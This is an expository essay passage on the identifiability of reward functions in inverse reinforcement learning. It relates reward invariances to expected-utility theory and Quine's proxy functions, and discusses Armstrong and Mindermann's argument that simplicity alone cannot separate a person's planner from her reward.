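The best-known harmless redundancy is in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk. If a person maximises expected utility, replacing her utility function U with aU + b, where a is positive, changes none of her choices between lotteries. No other replacement preserves her choices between all lotteries. Her utility for an apple can therefore be 3 or 30 depending on the scale, just as the same temperature can be written as 20°C or 68°F.

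Rewards have the same redundancy if we treat complete courses of events as the prizes and the return as their utility. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant changes the unit of the return and preserves all preferences between lotteries over courses of events. Potential shaping also preserves these preferences for any given starting state. It shifts the zero point of the return by Φ(s₀), and the potentials of later states affect only when the reward arrives.

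W and L are equivalent under successor redistribution because the agent never faces a choice that would separate them, not because they are two ways of writing down the same preferences. A choice between a certain win and a certain loss would separate them, but none of the agent's actions in the original environment makes a win certain. As Skalse and Abate note, policies in a given environment can produce only some of the possible lotteries over courses of events.

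The unit of reward is redundant only for some kinds of agent. Doubling the reward changes a Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour unless β is also halved, because its choices depend only on the product of β and the action values. Similarly, by Wiewiora's argument, changing a learner's starting estimates can offset a change in the potential. In both cases, behaviour determines a combination of the reward and the decision procedure, but not each separately.

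### Quine's proxy functions

The philosopher W. V. Quine described a more radical redundancy, in what words refer to, in works from *Ontological Relativity* (1969) to *Pursuit of Truth* (1990). A proxy function assigns each thing a unique proxy. Quine reinterprets a language so that every name refers to the proxy of what it used to refer to, and every predicate applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to.

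Suppose the function swaps Everest and K2 and leaves everything else alone. "Everest" now refers to K2, and "K2" refers to Everest. "Is higher than" also changes, so that it holds of K2 and Everest in that order. "Everest is higher than K2" is therefore still true, and every other sentence keeps its truth value too, because the names and the predicates change together. Speakers would agree to the same sentences in the same circumstances under either interpretation. Quine concluded that no fact determines which interpretation is right, except relative to a chosen way of translating the language.

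Potential shaping is similar in that its changes to the rewards for individual transitions offset each other in every environment with the same discount factor, so comparisons between complete trajectories stay the same. One could say that for an exact maximiser the reward for a single transition means nothing apart from the returns it contributes to, much as Quine held that the reference of a single word has no significance apart from the sentences that contain it.

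The comparison with Quine's reinterpretation fails for the other changes. His reinterpretation works in all circumstances, but successor redistribution compensates only at particular odds. Replacing R1 with R2 involves no compensation, since it preserves the best option but changes the order of the other two. It is like a translation that preserves the truth of the few sentences a listener has heard so far but makes others false. The listener's problem is a lack of evidence, which Quine distinguished from his own problem, since his would remain even with all possible evidence. Most ambiguity about rewards is also a lack of evidence, because an observer could reduce it by changing the odds, removing an option or watching a noisier agent.

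### Differences that no test would show

Some philosophers hold that a difference no test would show is not a real difference, and William James made a similar principle central to his *Pragmatism* (1907). This view explains why nobody argues about the true zero of a utility scale. It doesn't imply that W and L are the same, because a test at other odds would distinguish them, even if nobody ever runs it.

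People who accept the principle can still disagree about which tests count. In Skalse and Abate's example of a single rewarded action, one reward function gives 1 for one outcome and 0.5 for the other, and a second swaps the two numbers. No environment with these states and actions would reveal which outcome an exact maximiser prefers. A direct choice between two courses of events that differ only in the outcome would reveal it, but someone outside the environment would have to offer that choice. The two rewards differ if such hypothetical choices count as tests but, at least for exact maximisers, not if only behaviour in an environment counts.

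A broad enough set of tests can reveal almost everything about a reward. Skalse and colleagues consider a noisy judge who compares trajectory fragments, including a single transition against an empty fragment. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so with β = 1 (a higher β means less noise), the judge prefers a transition worth 2 to the empty fragment 88% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the observer knows β, such comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition exactly, including its zero point and scale.

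The judge in this result values a fragment only by the rewards within it. A real person might also consider how much the fragment improves her prospects. If she adds γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀) to the return of a fragment that leads from s₀ to s_n in n steps, she gives the same answers as a judge who has the shaped reward and ignores prospects. So the observer again needs to know how the person's judgements depend on her reward.

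### Behaviour in other circumstances and internal structure

On an opposing view, two agents want different things if their behaviour would differ in some circumstances, even if those circumstances never arise. Similarly, a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. By this standard, the agents with W and L already want different things at even odds, because their behaviour would differ if winning became more likely.

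The rewards W and L lead to different behaviour at new odds only if the agent uses its reward again, by planning or training at those odds. Suppose training at even odds produces the same fixed rule under either reward, which is to gamble. An agent following that rule will still gamble when the chance of winning rises to 0.9. The difference between W and L is then only a fact about how the agent was trained, and doesn't affect what it would do now.

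If an agent does store its reward, someone could tell W from L by reading the stored numbers, without changing the odds. Inspection can also reveal differences that don't affect behaviour. Wiewiora's two learners, one with a shaped reward and one with higher starting estimates, make the same choices but store different estimates. If an engineer reset all the estimates to zero halfway through training, the two learners could behave differently afterwards. So someone who cares only about possible behaviour can accept this internal difference as real, if tampering with the agent's memory counts as a test.

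The stored numbers still need interpretation. One program may store rewards and look for the plan with the largest total, while another stores the same numbers with the opposite sign and looks for the smallest total. Engineers usually call the second program's numbers costs, and they don't conclude that its goal is the opposite of what it achieves. They can tell a cost from a reward because they know how the rest of the program uses the numbers.

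### When the way of planning is also unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how a person turns her reward into behaviour. They call this process the planner, p, and a person with reward R follows the policy π = p(R). The planner includes all her skill, mistakes and biases. The observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy and wants to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

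If the planner is unknown, behaviour alone gives no information about the reward. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and follow that policy. Under Skalse and colleagues' test, this ambiguity is harmless only if the reward is used in a way that gives the same result for every reward.

A machine that tries to help this person has no safe policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the machine follows, there is some reward under which its expected loss is at least half the greatest possible loss. If there are two options and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the greatest possible loss is 2, from picking an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Tossing a fair coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no policy can guarantee a smaller one.

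An obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward. They show that three absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follow π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise |
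| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise |

Any program that outputs a planner and a reward can be made to output the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. Another short addition turns the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. If the two additions take c bits in total, each of these absurd explanations is at most c bits longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

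They also define an anti-planner, −p, which turns each reward into the policy p would produce for its negative. The anti-planner with the reward −R therefore produces the same policy as p with R. The driver choosing between two roads might like arriving early and choose well, or hate arriving early and reliably choose what she hates. Both explanations predict the same trips whatever the roadworks, so observing her in extra environments no longer narrows down her reward, as it did when the observer assumed she was rational. Asking her doesn't help either if her answers are part of her policy, because the anti-planner would produce the same answers. This comes closer to Quine's redundancy than any change to the reward alone, since the changes to the planner and the reward compensate for each other everywhere.

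The two explanations predict the driver's behaviour equally well, but the choice between them matters when a machine is meant to help her. If it accepted the anti-planner and maximised −R on her behalf, it would try to make her late.

### How strong the argument from simplicity is

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, but they only conjecture that a reasonable explanation is more complex. In support, they point to how much detail a reasonable explanation would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to put a number on every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Centuries of work on human rationality have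 not produced a simple method for separating what people want from how they plan.

These points show that a reasonable explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. Human behaviour is complex too, and if it really comes from something like a reward and a planner, the shortest program may well contain them. The same argument also seems to apply to physics, since one could split the history of the universe into an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens, yet few physicists would conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

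A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so an explanation 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. An absurd explanation within c bits of the shortest could therefore still be very improbable. But whether the planner with R or the anti-planner with −R has the shorter program may depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could design a language in which the reasonable explanation has the shortest code. Observing the driver doesn't show which language to use.

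Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which concern what people want or how rationally they plan and can't be deduced from behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few would be enough, so that an observer need not assume that people are rational apart from random noise. Someone who believes that only testable differences are real can either deny that there is any fact about whether the driver likes arriving early, or hold that the assumptions people use to interpret each other are part of what it means to want something.

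### Learners that favour some rewards over others

A learning algorithm has to return a single reward even if many fit the data, and its inductive bias may favour rewards that transfer well. Skalse and Abate model this bias as a fixed rule for picking one of the rewards that fit. They prove that no such rule gives the right result for every possible true reward unless the ambiguity was already harmless. If two true rewards produce the same data, the rule picks the same reward for both, which can't be right for both if they require different results. For example, a rule that picks W when the data show an agent gambling at even odds is wrong about every agent whose true reward is L.

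An inductive bias helps somewhat if approximate answers are good enough, because a rule that picks a reward near the middle of the consistent set can halve the worst error. But after a change in the odds or the discount factor, some consistent rewards are at or near the maximum STARC distance of 1 from each other, so by the triangle inequality the worst error of any rule is still at least 0.5. This is equivalent to an angle of 60 degrees between the learned and the true reward, after removing the effects of shaping and redistribution.

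A bias can do much better than this if the true reward belongs to the class it favours. For example, Skalse and Abate note that if every candidate gives a reward for only one transition, no two candidates differ by potential shaping, so their theorem about new discount factors no longer applies. Fu and colleagues used another such bias by restricting rewards to those that depend only on the state, and the rewards they learned transferred well in some of their experiments.

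Data from the original environment can't confirm that the true reward belongs to the favoured class. But if the observer knows how the agents plan, she can check the bias against her experience with similar agents. If nearly everyone who gambled at even odds keeps gambling when the odds improve, she has good evidence for preferring W to L the next time. A similar record would not help her choose between the driver who likes arriving early and the one who hates it and always chooses badly, because these two would behave alike in every experiment.
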